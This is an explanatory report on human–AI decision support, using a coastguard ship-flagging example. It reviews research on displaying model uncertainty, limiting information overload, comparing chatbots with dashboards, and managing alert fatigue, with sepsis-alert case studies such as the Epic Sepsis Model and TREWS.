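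A good reason to show a probability as well as a label is that some mistakes are worse than others. A platform that flags ships above 0.5 in effect treats a wasted trip and a missed smuggler as equally bad, even if the officer disagrees. (A later section covers thresholds for raising alerts.) In a medical example from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma does more harm.

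The formula compares only two actions. A five-minute radio call that might settle the question could be better than both.

### Numbers, words and ranges

The same doubt can appear on the ship's record in several formats.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "87% likely to be smuggling" | Can look more exact than the data allow |
| Frequency | "About 9 in 10 ships with this score were smuggling" | Needs enough past cases with known outcomes |
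| Words | "Probably smuggling" | Readers take the same word to mean different things |
| Range | "Will reach territorial waters between 03:05 and 03:40" | Suits quantities better than yes-or-no questions |
| Set | "Cargo transfer or refuelling" | Does not show which answer is more likely |

Frequencies specify which cases the number refers to. From "87%" alone, users can't tell whether the figure describes this ship, ships like it or the model in general.

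Expressing confidence in words feels natural, but small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm pretty sure" 52 percent of the time and on answers that began with "I'm pretty confident" 84 percent of the time. The paper's percentages all move in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but a 32-point gap is hard to dismiss. A platform that uses words to express confidence should choose them from a short, fixed list and show the probability that each one stands for.

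The evidence for showing ranges is mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which people decided better with an estimate and an interval than with the estimate alone. Even experts often misread error bars, however, according to *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The same paper cites an experiment on house prices in which a plot of possible values made people slow down and think more analytically, which is an advantage if the decision-maker has time.

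### Sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right one, say 90 percent of the time. In a simple version, the software would handle encounters between ships as follows:

1. It takes 99 past encounters with known explanations that were not in the training data.
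2. For each one, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct explanation from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new encounter, it lists every explanation whose result is no higher than the cutoff, which here means every explanation with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives 0.55 to a cargo transfer, 0.25 to refuelling, 0.12 to fishing and 0.08 to a chance meeting, the officer sees "cargo transfer or refuelling". In a clearer case, the officer would see only one explanation, so a longer list indicates more doubt.

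The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new encounter comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee is an average over many cases and does not apply to each set. Suppose the sets contain the right answer in 95 percent of 900 encounters on ordinary nights but only 45 percent of 100 encounters on nights with GPS interference. The overall rate is 90 percent, yet on nights with interference the officer would do better to assume that the set is wrong. Even specialists write as if the guarantee covered the single case. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a patient whose 95 percent set contains diseases B and D has one of them "with 95% probability", the reading Hullman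 and colleagues warn against.

The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from old ones, such as when smugglers change their methods. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee, which formally holds for samples of any size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few past cases. The actual hit rate can then be well below the promised one.

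*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of these sets. In the main experiment, 450 online participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in comments or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, which included the correct answer about as often as the three answers did. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers on all three tasks, though not consistently faster. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. On two of the tasks, however, the model's top answer was correct more often than the people who saw the sets.

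Cresswell and colleagues did not show anyone a confidence score, so their trial can't establish whether sets are better than percentages. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared the two more directly. Its 600 participants saw either no prediction, one prediction with its score, ten predictions with scores, or a conformal set without scores. Sets did not help with easy images. On easy corrupted images, people were right about 80 percent of the time with sets and 90 percent with a single scored prediction. On hard corrupted images, accuracy was highest with sets, even though they often contained dozens of labels. On hard uncorrupted images, accuracy with sets was 74 percent when the sets were small and 53 percent when they were large. The small and large sets were for different images, so set size may not explain the whole drop.

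Sets therefore seem most useful for hard cases in which the model's top answer is often wrong. They are less useful for deciding whether to send the boat, because the threshold formula needs a probability and a set such as "cargo transfer or refuelling" doesn't include one. A ranked set with a calibrated probability beside each answer would help with both.

### Confidence scores and decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. Each worker made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw a message that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

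Workers who saw the message switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. Without the message, workers trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level. Although the message had its intended effect on trust, it did not make the final decisions more accurate. The AI was right 75 percent of the time and the workers 65 percent. Workers were less accurate than the AI even when its confidence was low, so replacing its doubtful predictions with their own did not help.

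Each combination of conditions had only nine workers, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may improve decisions when people know things the model does not. Some of their workers knew one fact the model did not, the person's marital status, but it made little difference. The coastguard officer can radio the ship, and so is better placed to learn things the model does not know.

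### How language models express doubt

Language models usually express confidence in words, and those words may have little to do with how likely the models are to be right. In a 2023 experiment, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a search engine built on a language model, and half of those answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…".

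| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% |

Hedging by the AI made people more accurate, but they still accepted many more wrong answers than people without the AI. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

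The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still made people more cautious, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time but could backfire with a better system. Among people who saw first-person hedges, accuracy was three or four percentage points lower on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was right, and about eight points higher when it was wrong. If those differences carried over to a system that is right nine times in ten, hedging 1,000 answers at random would lose about 30 correct decisions and gain about eight. This may help explain the result in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) that hedging made people less likely to accept AI answers but no more accurate.

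The system should express more doubt when the model is more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports a study in which 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. They saw only the answer and its explanation, while the researchers could calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The study used three models that are now old, including GPT-3.5.

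On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent summary on the ship's record could have the same effect.

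Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. For these, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers did not improve, because, like the workers who predicted incomes, few of them knew enough to correct the model.

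### Do operators ignore or misread probabilities?

Telling people how likely the system is to be wrong may make little difference in practice if busy people do not think in probabilities. Several recent experiments support the claim that people largely ignore them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8 percent of the time, well below what they could have expected from copying it.

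Some people rely on confidence too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked facts with different kinds of AI help. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and selected evidence. The verdict may have caused most of the overreliance, but showing confidence evidently did not prevent it. The researchers also used confidence behind the scenes to combine human and AI ratings, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either alone.

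The claim that people misread probabilities is weaker, at least when they get practice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers and its confidence in each, with no other information, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. One group had an overconfident AI and learned to discount its stated confidence. They were right in 55 percent of their first ten judgements and 87 percent of their last ten, after about 40 rounds of feedback. People had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 percent of that group failed to learn the pattern.

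Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may not have to eliminate miscalibration if people can learn to correct for it. Relying on this would be risky for the coastguard. Li and Steyvers' participants found out immediately whether each judgement was right, whereas the officer learns the truth only about ships that a patrol inspects, perhaps weeks later. New officers would also have to learn the correction, and a software update could suddenly make it wrong.

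The platform can keep a record of its accuracy for officers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. A line such as "right in 150 of the last 200 cases marked 90%" would give a new officer some of what others learn by using the system. But if the coastguard already has those figures, it would be simpler to correct the score and display 75 percent instead of 90.

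## How much should be on the screen at once?

A line about the system's past accuracy takes a few seconds to read, but the flagged ship's record could also show the date and source of every fact, the evidence for each match, the weight of each input, similar past cases and a range for the arrival time. Each helps with some decision, yet an officer who has to read them all at 2:10 a.m. may miss the one this decision depends on.

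### Why more information can make decisions worse

According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), researchers often draw the relation between information and decision quality as an upside-down U. More information helps at first, but beyond some point people lose sight of their priorities and have trouble recalling what they read earlier.

One reason is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. The officer found the bad match in the ship's record by comparing reports in pairs. Since n reports make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, three reports need three comparisons but ten need 45, and nobody can keep the results of 45 comparisons in mind. Plotting the reports on a chart helps because the officer can see which ones are far apart.

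Searching also takes time, even when every fact is easy to understand. If a record lists 60 facts in no useful order, the officer reads about 30 of them on average before finding the right one. They have to read all 60 to confirm that a fact is missing.

Irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of relevant ones. A fact that is equally common among smuggling and innocent ships, such as a blue hull, should leave the officer's estimate unchanged. But people may judge a case by roughly averaging its facts. Suppose the officer rates two facts 9 out of 10 for suspicion, then rates three neutral ones 5. The average drops from 9 to 6.6, although the officer has learned nothing in the ship's favour.

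### The apartment experiments

Showing people how a model works can have a similar downside. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Some people saw a model that used two of these facts, and others saw one that used all eight. Some could also read the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others could not see how the model worked. The models gave the same estimates for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

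Participants saw twenty ordinary apartments and then two strange ones. The last had three bathrooms but only one bedroom in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high. People who could read the model's formula stayed closer to this bad estimate than people who couldn't see it, although the researchers had expected them to be better at noticing the mistake. On the other strange apartment, which had a real selling price, people with the formula were again less accurate, and people with no model were the most accurate.

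People priced ordinary apartments more accurately with every version of the model, missing by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 without it. Seeing the model's formula helped people predict its estimates when it had two inputs, but not when it had eight. With two inputs, people who saw the formula missed the model's estimate by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 for people who did not see it. With eight inputs, people who saw the formula missed by $261,000, the largest error of the four groups, compared with $239,000 for people who did not.

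A second experiment with typical US prices gave much the same results. In the third, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did any harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the formula might have distracted people from the odd apartment, or might have helped them guess the model's high price, which then pulled their own estimate upwards.

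To separate the two explanations, the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and showed half the participants a message saying that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula still did worse than people with a black box when there was no message, but the difference disappeared when there was one. This supports the first explanation, though nobody measured where people looked.

"Overload" may be too strong a word, because the formula in the fourth experiment had only two inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they mean competition for visual attention, not an overfull working memory. Adding a message about the apartment also removed the harm, even though it put more text on the screen. This suggests that the ship's record should prioritize "hull and radar contact were 17 miles apart" over the model's formula.

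### When more disclosure helped

Military research on robots and other software agents has produced better results for disclosure. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what an agent should tell its operator, using three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

- Level 1 covers the agent's goal, current state and proposed action: "Send the boat to meet the ship north of the headland."
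- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "The ship is silent, and the boat has fuel for 60 miles."
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is: "They will probably meet at 03:20, but the ship may turn."

Two of those researchers, Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, later helped test the effect of more disclosure. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a main plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

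Participants performed better as the agent disclosed more. They also trusted it more and found it more usable, and their workload and response time did not measurably increase. In earlier experiments, transparency improved performance but made the work slower and more demanding, so disclosing more on other displays may still slow people down or add to their workload.

The most likely reason these results differ from the apartment experiments is that the screens showed different kinds of information. An operator who knows the commander's intent can compare it with the agent's reasoning and see what the agent has overlooked. Someone who knows that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom still has to notice, without help from the formula, that three bathrooms are absurd in a small apartment.

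The vehicle study's task also made errors easier to catch. The agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas the strange apartments came after twenty ordinary ones. A second plan on the screen also gave people something to compare with the first.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) provides some support for the explanation based on the kind of information. When people worked with an AI that recommended trajectories, showing them the information about the surroundings that the AI had used increased their workload, but it also reduced overreliance and improved the team's results when the AI was unreliable. Letting people interact more with the suggested solution worked less well. When the AI was always right, this increased workload and left people with a poorer shared picture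 of the situation.

### Filtering and ranking

The most obvious way to reduce the load is to hide what seems unimportant, as when the coastguard's platform narrows 300 ships to 31. But patrols then inspect only those 31, so a smuggler among the other 269 never appears in the records as a mistake, and the filter can look excellent even if it misses many smugglers.

Ranking keeps every ship on the list, but officers who run out of time never reach the bottom. Similarly, before the strike on Minab, analysts with thousands of entries to update left fixed sites for later.

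A platform can estimate how many ships its filter wrongly hides by showing the officer a few hidden ships at random. Suppose the officer opens five a night and finds over a month that three of the 150 deserved a flag. That rate of 2 percent implies about five missed ships among the 269 hidden each night. An estimate based on three cases is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to fifteen, but without the sample the coastguard would have no estimate. The screen should also show how many ships the filter has hidden and by what rule, so that the officer can loosen it on a quiet night.

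Filtering facts within a record is risky too. A display of only the "top two reasons" for the flagged ship's score would leave out the ship's steady speed, the only fact against the flag.

### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure, as in the layered drill-down, shows the essentials first and the rest on request. *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2018) compared making people go through information about an agent's reasoning in a fixed order with letting them choose which parts to see. Choosing reduced their workload without affecting their performance. It also increased their trust in the agent, which is an advantage only if the agent is trustworthy.

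People seem to like receiving explanations gradually. In *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) showed prototypes to 30 users of an AI writing tool and to 50 people in a study of a medical tool, including eight doctors and eight medical students. They preferred explanations in small steps and cared about the order of the steps. Like other user ratings, this feedback is weak evidence that the design would improve diagnoses.

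The main risk of putting evidence behind a click is that an officer who has no doubts won't open it. A button labelled "Satellite image conflicts with radar" gives them more reason to reconsider than one labelled "More details". Designers can hide evidence fairly safely if the first screen shows when that evidence is unusual. Several layers of menus would bring back the searching that progressive disclosure is supposed to remove.

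### Summaries and views for different roles

A summary saves reading time by combining facts, but it can hide doubts about how they are connected. "The ship went silent and met another vessel" is short and clear, but it states a doubtful match as fact. A better sentence would be "The ship went silent at 23:40; a satellite image may show it beside another vessel, but radar suggests otherwise." If the officer then corrects the match, the platform should update both the sentence and the label.

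A view fitted to a role leaves out what the person in that role does not need. The patrol boat's crew needs the ship's position, its course and the state of the sea. An analyst needs the evidence behind the matches, and the duty commander needs to know what else the boat might have to do that night. But people can then discuss the same ship while looking at different facts, each assuming that somebody else has checked the rest. On the Vincennes, the airliner's altitude was on the consoles but not on the large screens that the captain was watching.

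Every role should therefore see the ship's identity, the time of each observation, and any warning or conflict. If the analyst's view marks a match as doubtful but the commander's view shows only a red icon, the commander will decide whether to send a boat without seeing that warning.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A platform can provide information when operators ask for it instead of arranging it in advance. Two related studies used invented factory data to compare dashboards of charts and tables with chatbots based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

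The smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), had 20 participants, mostly computer science students. Each completed one simple and one harder task with each interface, so every comparison on a single task involved about ten people per interface. In the simple tasks, participants had to find a fact. In the harder ones, they had to make a choice, such as which cutting machine would save the most energy by switching itself off when idle.

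The chatbot was clearly faster than the dashboard on two of the four tasks and clearly more accurate on one. On average, people reported less mental effort with the chatbot on every task, but the difference was clear only on the first. If speed mattered, 15 people said they would use the chatbot and three said the dashboard. If they needed to be confident, 18 said they would use the dashboard, and nobody chose only the chatbot.

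Interviews helped explain this split. Participants liked getting an answer from the chatbot without holding numbers in mind, and some got lost in the dashboard or found it overwhelming. But the dashboard let them see the underlying values. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same question again, which can reveal an unstable answer but not a mistake that the model repeats.

The larger experiment, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used one interface for three tasks, which got harder as they required combining more pieces of information. In the first, they only had to find the day with the lowest consumption. The experiment measured accuracy and time, and participants rated their mental effort on a standard questionnaire.

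| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easy task. It was also seven points more accurate on that task, but the paper's analyses give conflicting results on whether this difference is reliable. Neither interface was clearly more accurate on the other two tasks. Managers reported less effort with the chatbot on all three. In the results, this advantage shrank to a little under half its original size as the tasks became harder, but it is wrongly described in the discussion section as having disappeared.

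Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answers alone than on what they had found in the dashboard, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could check the result with another tool.

A chatbot gives information one answer at a time, so the user has to remember earlier answers to compare them. A dashboard shows the values side by side. This would explain why the chatbot did relatively worse on the harder tasks, but practice might explain it too. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users had become more familiar with their interface by the time they reached the harder ones. Some of the chatbot's speed may also have come from users pasting in the wording of a task. The 29 users who pasted in at least part of it finished about a minute sooner on average than those who didn't.

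Newer models would probably answer more of the hard questions correctly, so people might need to make fewer comparisons themselves, but they would still need a way to check the answers. Both papers suggest combining the interfaces, so that a chatbot's answer opens the relevant chart, but neither tested this.

For the coastguard, a chatbot has the same weakness as evidence behind a click, because an officer who trusts the flag has no reason to ask even a good question like "Was the ship near another vessel at 01:05?" One participant in the student study pointed out that an overview is useful when people don't yet know what to ask.

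### Three layers for the flagged ship

A fact belongs on the first screen if it could change what the officer does in the next few minutes, or if it shows that something else on the screen may be wrong. Facts that help the officer check a doubt can be one click away. Facts needed only later, to investigate an incident or repair the model, can go in the archive.

| Layer | What it holds | Reason |
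|---|---|---|
| First screen | Radar position, course and speed at 02:10 | The boat would go there |
| First screen | "Probable cargo transfer: 87%, or 57% without the disputed image" | Shows how much depends on the doubtful match |
| First screen | "Hull and radar contact 17 miles apart at 01:05" | Gives the officer a reason to check |
| First screen | AIS silent since 23:40, with tonight's level of GPS interference | Silence means less when interference is high |
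| First screen | "Steady at 12 knots" | The strongest fact against the flag |
| First screen | Expected arrival in territorial waters, 03:05 to 03:40 | Shows how long the officer has to decide |
| One click away | Satellite image and radar picture from 01:05, side by side | Lets the officer check the conflict |
| One click away | Weight of each input, what-if controls and similar past cases | Useful once the officer doubts the score |
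| One click away | Owner, length and earlier inspections | Useful for a radio call or a boarding |
| Archive | Original AIS messages and radar returns | Investigators may need to reconstruct the night |
| Archive | Model version, full formula and training data | Developers need them to find a fault |
| Archive | Old values and corrections, with names and reasons | Someone may have to reverse a correction |

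The percentages assume that the score is calibrated. If it isn't, the first screen should show the label and the conflict without them.

Suppose the first screen takes 15 seconds to read and the second layer takes two minutes. Reading the first screen for all 31 flagged ships takes just under eight minutes. If five of them show a conflict, reading the second layer for those takes another ten. If both layers were on the first screen, reading all 31 records would take about 70 minutes, and the officer would probably start skimming well before the end.

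What belongs in each layer can differ from ship to ship. The owner's name belongs on the first screen if the ship changed hands yesterday and the new owner has a record of smuggling. But important lines should keep the same position on every record, so officers don't have to search for them. If the system detects no GPS interference, the line should read "GPS interference: none detected" instead of disappearing.

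## When should the system interrupt the operator?

Even a well-arranged record helps only if the officer opens it. An alert, such as a pop-up or an alarm sound, can direct someone to the right ship or patient in time, but it also interrupts their other work. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from hospitals, where software warns staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delayed treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality.

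### The arithmetic of alerts

Software that monitors patients can alert staff to an ill patient (a hit), stay silent about an ill patient (a miss), alert staff to a healthy patient (a false alarm), or correctly stay silent about a healthy patient. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who don't.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and its software has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The software raises 16 true alerts and misses four patients. It also raises 98 false alerts, one for 10 percent of the 980 other patients. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or about one in seven, are right.

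Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to one. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same software would raise 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three alerts would be correct.

Most systems give each patient a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. With invented numbers, moving the threshold might have these effects on the original 1,000 patients, if checking an alert takes five minutes:

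| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 1 in 5 | 5 hours |
| Medium | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 1 in 7 | 9.5 hours |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 1 | 245 | 1 in 14 | 22 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds four more patients, with about 12 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from medium to low finds three more, with 49 extra false alarms for each. Weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss, as in the patrol boat example, would show whether finding those last three justifies the extra alarms. But that comparison assumes that staff check the 264th alert as carefully as the first.

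Scoring patients repeatedly adds to the number of alerts. Software that recalculates every 15 minutes scores each patient 96 times a day. Even if each score had only a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm for a healthy patient, 980 healthy patients would produce about 94 false alarms a day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many published tests evaluate the model once per patient. This can hide how often staff would see an alert.

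### Why people stop responding

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or less carefully, after too many alerts. Ignoring some alerts can be sensible when each check takes ten minutes and few checks reveal a problem. But a nurse who has dismissed six false alarms cannot tell without checking whether the seventh is real.

True alerts can also cause fatigue if they repeat what people already know. One doctor described an older sepsis pop-up as "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test whenever someone opened the chart, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. And alerts can upset people who take them seriously. Someone quoted by MedCity News (2021) said that sepsis warnings caused nurses moral distress, because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

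### What the industrial standards require

Control room operators in chemical plants and power stations have struggled with this problem for decades. Engineers add an alarm for each new point of possible failure until a serious fault sets off more alarms than anyone can handle. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* calls the resulting overload a frequent factor in industrial disasters. EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, also publishes the guide *Alarm Systems* (2024), better known as EEMUA 191 and now in its fourth edition. ISA-18.2 is the corresponding American standard.

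The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises what the two documents asked for at the time:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Required response | Every alarm indicates a problem that needs action from the operator |
| Average rate | About one alarm per console every ten minutes |
| Peak rate | No more than ten alarms in ten minutes |
| Time spent above that peak | Less than 1 percent |
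| Priority | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high |

The average rate reflects the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. The priorities work only if few alarms rank high, since operators can't tell which alarm to handle first when half of them are marked urgent. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when a stable plant misses these targets, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them.

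In 2011, many plants were far above the target of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, or one every 43 seconds. A companion guide to EEMUA 191, Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, says that meeting the recommendations may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and that the number of alarms is not the only thing that matters.

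Hospitals need a target for how many of their alerts are right, as well as for how often alerts occur. A sepsis alert is a prediction, whereas a pressure alarm usually reports something a sensor has measured. If one nurse handled all 114 alerts in the hospital example over a day, the average alert rate would be within the target, even though six in seven alerts were false. Requiring every alert to call for an action doesn't solve this, because examining a healthy patient is also an action.

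### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and let hospitals choose the score that triggered an alert. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external test of the model using records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

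Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of them and missed the other 1,709, or 67 percent. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only about one in eight flagged stays involved the illness. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Epic promised at least 76 percent in its information sheet.

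Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could most plausibly have helped these patients, who make up about one in 38 of the stays that the model flagged. If staff had re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one person who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but the system missed 67 percent of the cases even at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis.

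The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers calling this imprecise. The developers also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can learn to detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time overall, but only 53 percent before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

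*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a pop-up alert used in two emergency departments in Houston. It interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient whose sepsis score had reached 6. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert in 2023, 7.6 percent involved sepsis within six hours and 31.4 percent involved it at some point during the stay. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that such pop-ups can help only marginally.

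The number of alerts can also jump without any change to the software. In the first wave of COVID-19, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, so alerts per patient more than doubled (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Nurses at Michigan found the load untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts. By 2023, staff at one large health system were acknowledging only 13 percent of the alerts, according to the 2026 commentary.

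### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, interrupted people much less. An icon appeared in the doctor's list of patients, and the doctor could keep working without responding to it. Clicking the icon opened a page showing the patient's measurements, with stars beside those that most affected the model's output. The doctor could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information came in. Doctors could also order treatment from the same page.

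The developers also delayed alerts on purpose. Doctors wanted to verify a warning at the bedside, so the software alerted them only after the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This shortened the lead time.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one hospital. All preferred TREWS to the earlier pop-up. Few understood how the model worked, and they did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted it because of their own experience, colleagues' recommendations and outside studies. Some worried that others would stop assessing patients for themselves.

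Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591. Doctors or other qualified staff recorded a verdict on 89 percent of the alerts, 53 percent within an hour and 73 percent within three. They were less likely to respond in time when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

| | Epic Sepsis Model, first version | TREWS |
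|---|---|---|
| How the alert appeared | Pop-up on opening the chart (Houston) | Icon in the patient list |
| Stays or visits flagged | 18% (Michigan) | 7% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% (Michigan) | 82% |
| Flagged cases with sepsis | 12% (Michigan) | 25% |
| Alerts that staff answered | 13% (one health system, 2023) | 89% |

The comparison is rough because the studies defined sepsis differently and covered different hospitals. The two systems also differed in their models, staff training and institutional support, so the icon may account for only part of the difference in results. According to the 2026 commentary, clinicians' early involvement in designing TREWS was a major factor.

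A high response rate does not show that the responses were right. Doctors confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only about half of those patients met the researchers' definition of sepsis. Either the definition missed real cases or some doctors, influenced by the alerts, saw sepsis that wasn't there. Doctors also failed to confirm 29 percent of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met the definition.

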